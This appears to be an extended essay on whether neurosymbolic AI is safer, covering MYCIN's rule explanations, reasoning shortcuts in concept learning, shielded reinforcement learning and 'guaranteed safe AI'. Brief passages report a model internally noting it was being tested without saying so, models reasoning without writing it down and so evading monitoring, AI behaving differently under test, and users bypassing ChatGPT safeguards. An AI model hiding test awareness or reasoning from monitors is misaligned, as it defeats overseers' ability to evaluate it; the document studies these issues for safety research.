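Something can be complex in Legg's sense and still be readable. A telephone directory is highly complex, because no short program generates all its names and numbers, but anyone can look up an entry. The theorem counts against a short general predictor of any kind, symbolic or neural, but leaves open whether a long one could be as well organised as a directory.

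Legg also proves that, for any complexity level above a certain threshold, no consistent formal system can prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to that level. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 under reasonable assumptions. This limit applies to proofs of predictive power, so it would not stop an engineer from proving that the robot's rule engine never outputs "enter" when "person present" is true.

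### Readable where it matters

That example suggests a reply to the whole argument from complexity. Engineers can establish something important about a system without understanding all of it, by restricting how they build it so that certain questions become easy to answer. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but a reader can see that a program whose only loop runs exactly ten times will stop, even without knowing what it computes. Similarly, a rule engine that can only output "enter" or "wait" cannot send an email, however many rules it contains.

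A commenter on Wentworth's essay defended symbolic structure, arguing that more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives inspectors less to examine. The commenter considered neural networks about as bad as possible in this respect. For example, a large probabilistic diagram might have unreadable variables, but it could still combine them only in the ways its inference procedure allows. This seems a stronger argument for symbolic components than the claim that people can read them, though it applies only to the restricted component.

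Another reply is to keep a system's goals readable even if its knowledge is not. The learned world model could be hard to interpret, as long as the objective was short and separate from it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand that engineers verify a system's aims fits this approach, and the robot with a written objective has roughly this design. Wyeth also expects some benefit from being able to choose what an algorithm optimises. But an objective that penalises coming near a person relies on a concept of a person, which the learned part of the system supplies. Wentworth's question about labels therefore applies to the objective too, although for a handful of concepts instead of billions. A language model trained end to end has no separate objective of this kind, because its knowledge and its decisions depend on the same weights.

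A system can also be well understood and still be unsafe. One of Wyeth's commenters granted that understanding a design well could rule out particular failures, but added that often "it just means you know how the AI will kill you".

### What MYCIN left unexplained

Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, provided a practical test of the claim that symbolic systems are readable. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, identified bacterial infections and recommended drugs using rules its builders had obtained from physicians. When it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", the user could type WHY to see which rule depended on the answer, and type WHY again to see what that rule was for. In one recorded session, three such steps led from the question to a rule that gives the bacterium *E. coli* a weight of 0.4 as a possible cause when a patient with bacterial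 meningitis is taking steroids and only circumstantial evidence is available.

William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to use these rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He had assumed that experts' rules would make sense to students, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey explains what was missing. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is clearly worded but doesn't give the reason, that the drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay in April 1975 asking why this rule was so difficult to understand.

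The missing reason matters in unusual cases. A physician who knows about the teeth can decide that a child's life-threatening infection justifies the drug, but someone who has only the rule can't tell when to break it. The hospital robot would have the same problem if a nurse needed it to bring emergency medicine into an occupied room. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in MYCIN, whose rule for combining carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic leaves out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection. They explain that MYCIN's developers designed the rules largely for efficiency, so they often left out causes that experts already knew.

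Some of MYCIN's behavior also depended on how its rules were arranged. It tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it might consider alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543. The order of conditions within a rule often reflected a physician's strategy, but the program had no record of that strategy and could not explain it. The weights were also ambiguous, because they combined how likely a cause was with how important it was for the doctor to consider it. Clancey's original report, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), adds that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. This counts against the claim that symbolic systems are easy to control, as well as the claim that they are easy to understand.

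MYCIN did display the rules it was using, so a user who asked about steroids got a true account of that step. Clancey's remedy was to also write down the strategy, the categories of disease and the medical reasons behind each rule. The gaps in the explanations therefore came from what the developers had recorded, not from the use of symbols, but filling them made the system larger and took more work to maintain.

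A user can follow the handful of rules behind a single answer, but no one could check every statement in a system as large as Cyc for a bad one. Cyc contains tens of millions of statements, and reading just ten million of them, at one per second for eight hours a day, would take nearly a year. Maintenance was a burden even for far smaller commercial systems. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used in the 1980s to configure computer orders, grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep revising them as the products changed.

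### Can people judge a formal rule?

MYCIN's rules were at least close to English. Engineers who want guarantees usually write in formal logic, which many of them say people can read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of notations for stating what must be true and when. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

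Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that use formal methods. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. They also saw a specification in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always stay out of this area between the tenth and twentieth step". They had to decide which of three things was true: every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases after instruction and practice, and earned extra money for correct answers.

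On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, but worse than the 50% or so they would have scored by always answering "valid", since half of the specifications were valid. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people tended to prefer the English. Length made no significant difference either, within a range of 17 to 49 symbols. These specifications were short by the standards of real robots, so Byrnes's example of a model with five parameters may make even small systems sound easier to understand than they are.

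The errors were also mostly of the more dangerous kind, since participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when the question required them to consider all the plans. Familiarity with formal methods was only modestly associated with better scores. The 13 participants familiar with them were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

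People do better on simpler tasks involving formal specifications. In an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, summarised by Siu and colleagues, students on a formal specification course correctly interpreted symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Greenman and colleagues found that people with some training tended to do well at translating temporal logic into English, but made more mistakes translating English into temporal logic. Their participants were also better at judging whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula than Siu's participants were at judging all possible sequences.

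An auditor who asks why a hybrid system sent a robot into room 12 on Tuesday has to follow one chain of rules. An engineer who asks whether the rules would keep the robot out of every occupied room has to consider every situation that could arise, and reading the rules is a poor way to do that, even for experts. A computer can often do it instead if the specification is formal. Symbols may therefore help more by letting machines check a system than by letting people read it.

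Most participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were beginners, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict how professionals would perform on real robots. The experiment also had no comparison group that tried to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights. Such a group would surely have done worse. The results undermine the claim that formal rules are inherently readable, but provide little evidence about whether such rules are easier to understand than networks.

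### How readable neural networks have become

Reading a network directly has become much more feasible since 1a3orn wrote. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now works at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

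The earlier pessimism rested partly on neurons that seemed to have unrelated functions, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks run out of neurons and have to represent unrelated concepts with the same one. Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures are related concepts that grew out of one another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls his account a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how much variety still counts as one function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons have concise descriptions and that researchers can predict when they will be active.

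One of Cammarata's results complicates the argument that models are hard to interpret because the world is complex. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The subject matter was no simpler, so at least part of the difficulty had come from the design. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that the choice of design matters, although the more interpretable design was also a neural network.

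Describing every neuron would not explain what the whole network does. MYCIN's users could read every rule and still miss the strategy, and a language model has far more parts. Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authors' team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months.

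Some newer tools translate a network's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the pattern, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of another tool, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers, including intermediate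 steps in its reasoning.

These tools are becoming more necessary as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses translations of deployed models' internal activity in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

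## Do the symbols mean what their labels say?

Wentworth warned that a variable's label need not match what the variable responds to. In a neurosymbolic system this can happen even when the rules are correct, the training data contain no mistakes and the system gives the right answer every time. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls such a case a reasoning shortcut and traces it to how engineers usually train these systems. They give the network the correct final answers but not the correct concepts, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network can then learn any concepts that lead to the right answers. If the hospital robot's "person present" detector had learned from photographs labelled by people, it could still make mistakes, but it could not learn just any concept that led to the right answers.

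### Two digits and one rule

Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and passes its readings to a fixed rule. The rule outputs their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each training example is labelled only with the correct output. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 scores 100%, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ: XOR(a, b) = XOR(1 − a, 1 − b). Its loss is as low as that of a network that reads correctly, so training doesn't favour the correct reading, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

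Let g be the true concepts in an example, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule. Training does not rule out a wrong reading α whenever β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

This condition lets us count the shortcuts. The pairs 00 and 11 both give the answer 0, while 01 and 10 both give 1. For each of the four pairs, a network can output either of the two pairs that share its answer and still get the answer right. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In general, a group of M combinations with the same answer contributes a factor of M^M, and the total is the product of these factors. The XOR of three digits has two groups of four, so it allows 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 readings.

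These totals assume that the network processes the whole picture at once and can report any combination of digits in place of any other. If it must read each digit separately, using the same rule for each, it has only four options: read correctly, swap 0 and 1, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two always give 0, which is wrong when the digits differ, so the swap is the only shortcut left. With three digits the swap also fails, because it reads three 0s as three 1s, which give 1 instead of 0.

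The same reasoning explains how DeepProbLog could learn to recognise digits from their sums alone. Two copies of a digit c add up to 2c, which is different for every digit, so a network that reads each digit separately and sees every pair has only one way to get all the sums right. A network that sees fewer pairs has more ways to do so. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), considers a training set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

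### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Because the rule treats the two concepts the same way, a network can report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and the car will still stop when it should. Suppose engineers then reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the network reports a red light and the ambulance drives on, even though the new rule is sensible and the rule engine applies it correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts in general to symmetries like this one, where exchanging two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied.

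The hospital robot could fail in the same way. It is allowed to enter a room only if the door is open and no person is present. If its training examples are labeled only "enter" or "wait", the network can learn to classify a person standing in the doorway as a closed door. This is harmless while the robot waits at closed doors, but if the hospital later allows it to push them open, it could push into the person.

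In both cases the problem appears when somebody changes a rule. Advocates of hybrids cite editable rules as a main reason people could control such systems, but a shortcut can make a correct edit dangerous. It can also make explanations false. The car's explanation would be that it stopped for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian, whereas MYCIN's explanations at least accurately described the rule it was using. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would likewise give little assurance that it stops for actual pedestrians.

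On the original task, however, a shortcut doesn't make the answers less accurate or more likely to break the rules. A system that uses one can therefore be perfectly usable if it never changes and nobody relies on its explanations. The overview gives a similar example from research on agents that learn by trial and reward. An agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. It may confuse the two objects without losing any reward, and the confusion matters only when it reuses the concepts in another task.

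### What the experiments found

Marconato and colleagues tested three designs, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The last two penalize a network during training for breaking the rules. Semantic Loss calculates the penalty with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The first experiment used every possible combination of digits, so missing data could not explain the results. For each design, the researchers trained networks until 30 of them gave almost perfect answers, and then checked the concepts those networks had learned.

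On the XOR of three digits, every network learned a shortcut. The networks received the digits as numbers rather than images, so errors in image recognition were not the cause. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog networks learned a shortcut, as did 83% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case.

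Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. The next experiment trained the networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight made up of even digits and eight of odd ones. The even pairs included 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that labels 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right while misidentifying every digit. Semantic Loss scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums and 0.2 for its digits, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. These are F1 scores, which count both missed cases and false alarms. The table gives DeepProbLog's results on this task and two others, with and without some of the remedies.

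| Task | Addition to the training | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | none | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | redrawing the picture from the concepts | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| | labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | those labels, and a reward for using all concepts equally | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| | all three | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Sums of a few pairs of digits from 0 to 3 | none | 68.1 | 0.0 |
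| | products of the same pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving decisions | none | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | a reward for using all concepts equally | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | labels for the concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The driving task is the most realistic. It uses about 16,000 training frames from real dashcam videos, with four possible actions and 21 concepts such as "red light", "person" and "road clear". By the counting rule above, the number of readings that would lead to the right action in every situation has 904 digits. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score. Even with concept labels, the score reached only about 60, so recognising these things in street scenes was hard for the network. Some of the labels for left turns were also poor.

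The researchers also report results for an earlier model, CBM-AUC, that predicts the concepts and then chooses actions with learned weights instead of written rules. It scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts, slightly better on both than DeepProbLog with concept labels. Unlike DeepProbLog, CBM-AUC can't guarantee that its actions comply with the traffic rules. But the comparison suggests that accurate concept predictions came from the concept labels, and that the rules contributed little.

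*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks of this kind into a test suite called rsbench. The suite covers arithmetic, logic puzzles and driving. For most tasks it can generate test data that differ from the training data, which is where shortcuts do the most damage. It also includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network, by writing the conditions for a surviving reading as a logical formula and counting the formula's solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues tested both neurosymbolic systems and ordinary networks, extracting concepts from the latter by analysing their internal activity, and conclude that obtaining good concepts is far from solved in either.

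Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and several of the tasks were designed to produce shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in the overview that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and Bortolotti and colleagues call it the only general one that is certain to work. But people may have to label every combination of concepts to rule out every shortcut, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. In theory, a few labels can be enough. In the experiment with even and odd pairs, anyone who knows which pictures show a 4 and which show a 9 can work out all the other digits from the sums. Yet labels for those two digits did not help DeepProbLog until the researchers combined them with another remedy. In the driving task, labels for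 all the concepts raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three.

Training on several tasks at once can work as well as labelling. A network that learned only the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 could read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Multiplication exposes this reading, because 1 × 3 would give 0 × 4 = 0. When trained on both tasks, all three designs scored at least 98 for their concepts. The designers need correct answers for each extra task and must find tasks that separate the right concepts. The overview shows that adding "is the first digit larger?" to a small addition task excludes one shortcut but leaves another.

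A third remedy, which needs no labels, is to add a second network that has to redraw the original picture from the concepts. The first network can then no longer assign the same concept to a 3 and a 5. In the two-digit XOR task, this reduces the 16 remaining readings to four. It doesn't prevent swaps, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the first outputs a 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both redrawing and labelling. Redrawing also makes training slower and more complicated, and it is impractical for street scenes, where the network would first have to separate a pedestrian from the background.

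Reading each object separately is easy when the objects are digits in fixed positions. In a street scene, another program has to find the objects first, and it makes mistakes of its own. Designers can sometimes add a rule instead, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. If the training data includes scenes with a pedestrian next to a green light, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will break this rule in those scenes. This fix isn't available for addition, because adding such a rule would change what addition means.

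When shortcuts remain, a system can at least assign low confidence to the concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that existing systems usually don't, and proposes training several networks to get the right answers using concepts that differ as much as possible. One network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, but all of them would have to recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence in "pedestrian" and "red light" and high confidence in "green light". A car could treat low confidence as a reason to stop, and engineers could focus their labelling on the low-confidence concepts.

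Expressing doubt correctly is hard because many systems treat concepts as independent, as in the calculation for the robot at the door. In the XOR task, a system aware of the swap should respond to a picture of a 1 followed by a 0 by giving a probability of 0.5 each to "1, 0" and "0, 1", both of which lead to the right answer. If it stores a separate probability of 0.5 for each digit, it also gives "1, 1" and "0, 0" a probability of 0.25 each, and the rule then produces the wrong answer half the time. BEARS avoids this by keeping the networks separate until the end. Five to ten networks are usually enough, according to the overview. The method improved awareness more than the alternatives its developers tested, but it doesn't remove the shortcuts.

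### Large pretrained models

Designers of newer hybrids often take their concepts from a large model already trained on huge numbers of images and captions. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues expect this to help. A model probably has to distinguish pedestrians from red lights to match the images with their captions, so its earlier training works like a mixture of concept labels and extra tasks.

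Studies from 2025 by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues found that models trained on images and text can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Engineers who use such a model to label concepts cheaply may therefore introduce errors into training. Stein and colleagues (2025) had language models generate both the concepts and a program to solve a task. The models sometimes produced concepts that did not match the input, yet still reached high accuracy. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but reasoning shortcuts arise when a fixed rule leaves the concepts ambiguous, and here there was no fixed rule. Researchers don't yet know whether large models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they would need to extend the existing theory to find out.

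Systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts are at greater risk of learning symbols that don't mean what their labels say, because an error in the rules can compensate for an error in the concepts. Labelling the concepts helps less in these systems, because the network may learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rules.

### Testing a named concept

Defenders of hybrids can reply that a named concept can at least be tested directly. The hospital can show its robot 500 photographs of rooms, half with people in them, and count how often "person present" is correct. An unnamed feature inside an end-to-end network has no stated meaning to check. Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts using tests of this kind, which the overview recommends wherever labelled examples exist.

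The reply is good, but hybrids and ordinary networks differ less here than it suggests. Researchers can also choose a concept and look for it inside an ordinary network, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez did with "striped" and "horse-like". Testing a hybrid has a different advantage, which is that the robot's rule acts on the same variable that the hospital has tested. Finding a trace of "person" in an ordinary network doesn't show that the network uses it to decide anything.

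The test requires labelled examples, and a lack of them is usually what allowed the shortcut. Testing takes far fewer examples than training, but they have to include unusual combinations, such as a person standing in front of a closed door. Engineers who have no labels can instead train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks all give the right answers but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

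After a failed test, the fix depends on the kind of shortcut. If a network has swapped 0 and 1 throughout, engineers can exchange the labels. If it reports "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, no relabelling will separate them, and the network has to learn the difference from new examples.

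## What can be proved about a hybrid system?

The hospital robot's rule engine has only two concepts to combine, so an engineer can check all four cases and prove that it never outputs "enter" when "person present" is true. Engineers call such a proof formal verification.

A proof about a single moment is of limited use for a moving robot. If the robot is rolling towards a doorway at full speed when somebody steps into it, choosing "wait" may not stop it in time. The checker has to forbid approaching at that speed as well as entering while someone is there, so it must work out in advance where each action could lead.

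### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solve this problem for agents that learn by trial and reward. Their algorithm computes a shield that blocks any action that could lead to a violation, immediately or later. They use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has five steps:

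1. Engineers write the specification as an automaton, a diagram of states in which each new observation and action leads along an arrow to the next state. Reversing the valve after one second leads to an error state, and so does a water level outside the limits.
2. They write a rough model of the environment in the same form. It need not predict the water level exactly, but it has to allow for everything that could really happen. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and between zero and one litre a second flows out.
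3. A program combines the two diagrams into a game. In each turn the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The tank's game has 602 positions.
4. The program finds the positions from which the controller can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe positions and removes any in which the environment could leave the controller with no way to stay inside the set. Each removal can expose further positions, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining positions form the "winning region".
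5. While the agent runs, the shield blocks every action that might lead out of the winning region.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 is allowed, but once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres and bring the level to the forbidden 100. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

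A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or let the agent choose and then replace any forbidden choice with a safe one. With replacement, the agent may keep proposing forbidden actions after training. In one version, the agent receives the reward earned by the replacement action, so training does not discourage the forbidden proposals. The shield then has to stay in place for as long as the agent runs. A shielded robot could stay out of occupied rooms without having any tendency to avoid them, and the hospital would find this out only when somebody removed the shield.

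### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment does nothing the model excludes, an agent with a shield never produces a sequence of observations and actions that breaks the specification, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

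The guarantee applies from the start of training, when an agent may still be trying actions at random. It also applies to any learning algorithm, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the rough model, so details of the environment that are irrelevant to safety don't add to it. Computing an entire controller with the same guarantee is too difficult for complicated environments.

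The guarantee then depends on the model being correct. If a faulty regulator let in three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. A shield only has to work in environments that fit its model, so the algorithm counts a position as won once observations have contradicted the model. From then on, the shield no longer blocks anything. Engineers who want protection after that have to add a monitor that detects the contradiction and switches to a backup controller.

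The specification also refers to the observed water level, not the actual one. If the gauge sticks at 50 litres, the tank can overflow while every recorded level stays within the limits.

### One miss in 1,000

The robot's camera can fail in the same way as the gauge. Suppose an engineer has proved that the robot never enters a room while "person present" is true. The camera network misses a person in one of every 1,000 encounters on average, and each time it does, the robot goes in. If the encounters are independent, the chance that the robot enters at least one occupied room in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The proof is still correct, because it only covers what the robot does when the network has marked "person present" as true.

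To bring the chance below 1%, the network could miss only about one person in 100,000. A proof about the rule doesn't establish that figure, so the hospital would have to measure it. It would need about 300,000 test encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Real misses are also unlikely to be independent. A network that has learned to detect movement may miss the same motionless patient on every visit, so that one patient suffers many violations while most rooms have none.

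*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this calculation. If a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The paper also describes a standard remedy, which is to use separate sensors that fail independently. If two such sensors each fail once in 1,000 times, both fail together only once in a million. A robot with a camera and a heat sensor would then have about a 0.1% chance of a violation over 1,000 encounters. The independence needs its own evidence, since a thick blanket could hide a patient from both sensors.

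### Verifying the network instead

Engineers might hope to close the gap by verifying the camera network directly. With n yes-or-no concepts, there are 2^n possible situations for a rule engine to handle. Twenty concepts give about a million, which a computer can check one by one. For larger sets of rules, a solver can usually eliminate many situations at once, although the worst-case checking time still grows exponentially.

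A neural network has the same problem on a much larger scale. A unit that turns negative values into zero behaves in one of two ways, depending on its input, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs can also rule out many of these at once, but image networks have far more than 300 units.

The more basic difficulty is deciding what to prove. To specify formally that a network reports a person in every picture that shows one, engineers would have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show a person. They trained a network because nobody could write that definition. They can prove narrower properties, such as that dimming a particular photograph slightly will not change the network's answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole system instead, since engineers can define a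 collision even if they can't define correct object detection. But a proof that a robot avoids collisions then needs assumptions about how often, and in what circumstances, its detector fails.

Conventional code can also be hard to verify. The core of the seL4 operating system has about 8,700 lines, and a machine-checked proof shows that this code does exactly what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that experts had to work on the specification for years before any proof mattered. The robot's rule is easy to verify because it has only four cases, but a symbolic system the size of Cyc would be much harder.

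### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind from water tanks to the most capable AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They think people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions to forbid. An AI would then have to prove that each action it recommended was safe, even if nobody understood how the AI worked. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read.

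Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure of. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the hospital robot, the world model would cover the corridors, the ways people move and the camera's error rate. The specification might allow at most one collision in a million trips. The verifier would have to account for the 63% calculation instead of proving only that the rule engine works. The British research agency ARIA has a programme based on related ideas, and Ammann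 (2026) wrote its current thesis.

The case for all this work is that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on conditions in use resembling those during testing, which fails if an AI can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers rely on models of the physical world, but they know the loads and materials far better than anyone knows the surroundings of a general-purpose AI.

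### Modelling the world and the people in it

The software engineer Andrew Dickson objects to the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they had, engineers could rarely collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that practising engineers have understood for decades. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof based on current physics would still be relevant after the next revision of physics.

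Goertzel's point seems weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They partly concede Dickson's point, agreeing that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to infer from data.

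Proponents of safety proofs based on world models have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be impossible if nothing could predict the results. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

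The first reply works for errors that the designers have thought of and can estimate. It doesn't help with the faulty regulator if nobody considered that the inflow could reach three litres a second. The second doesn't account for the fact that a dangerous plan needs only one sequence of actions with predictable results, while a safety proof has to cover every sequence the system might choose. The third is right that the alternatives also rest on assumptions. Stating assumptions lets a regulatory body or a rival challenge them, but it doesn't make a guarantee strong enough to rely on.

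People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible, since it would amount to a general AI. They propose specifying a set of things people might do and having the verifier check all of them. For the robot, the set might include walking in any direction at up to two metres a second. The guarantee would not cover a child who runs faster than the limit, but a limit high enough for every child might force the robot to move very slowly past every door. This compromise is workable for collisions but much less promising for a chatbot that could harm people through what they come to believe.

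### Specifying harm

A system can also meet a specification that leaves out what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Designers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable planner may find actions that score well on the substitute and still do damage. A specification may therefore have to become more accurate as the system becomes more capable.

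The paper replies that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that better AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. It also allows a specification written in logic to use neural networks for concepts that nobody can define by hand. That would make specifications much easier to write but bring back the problem of the robot's camera.

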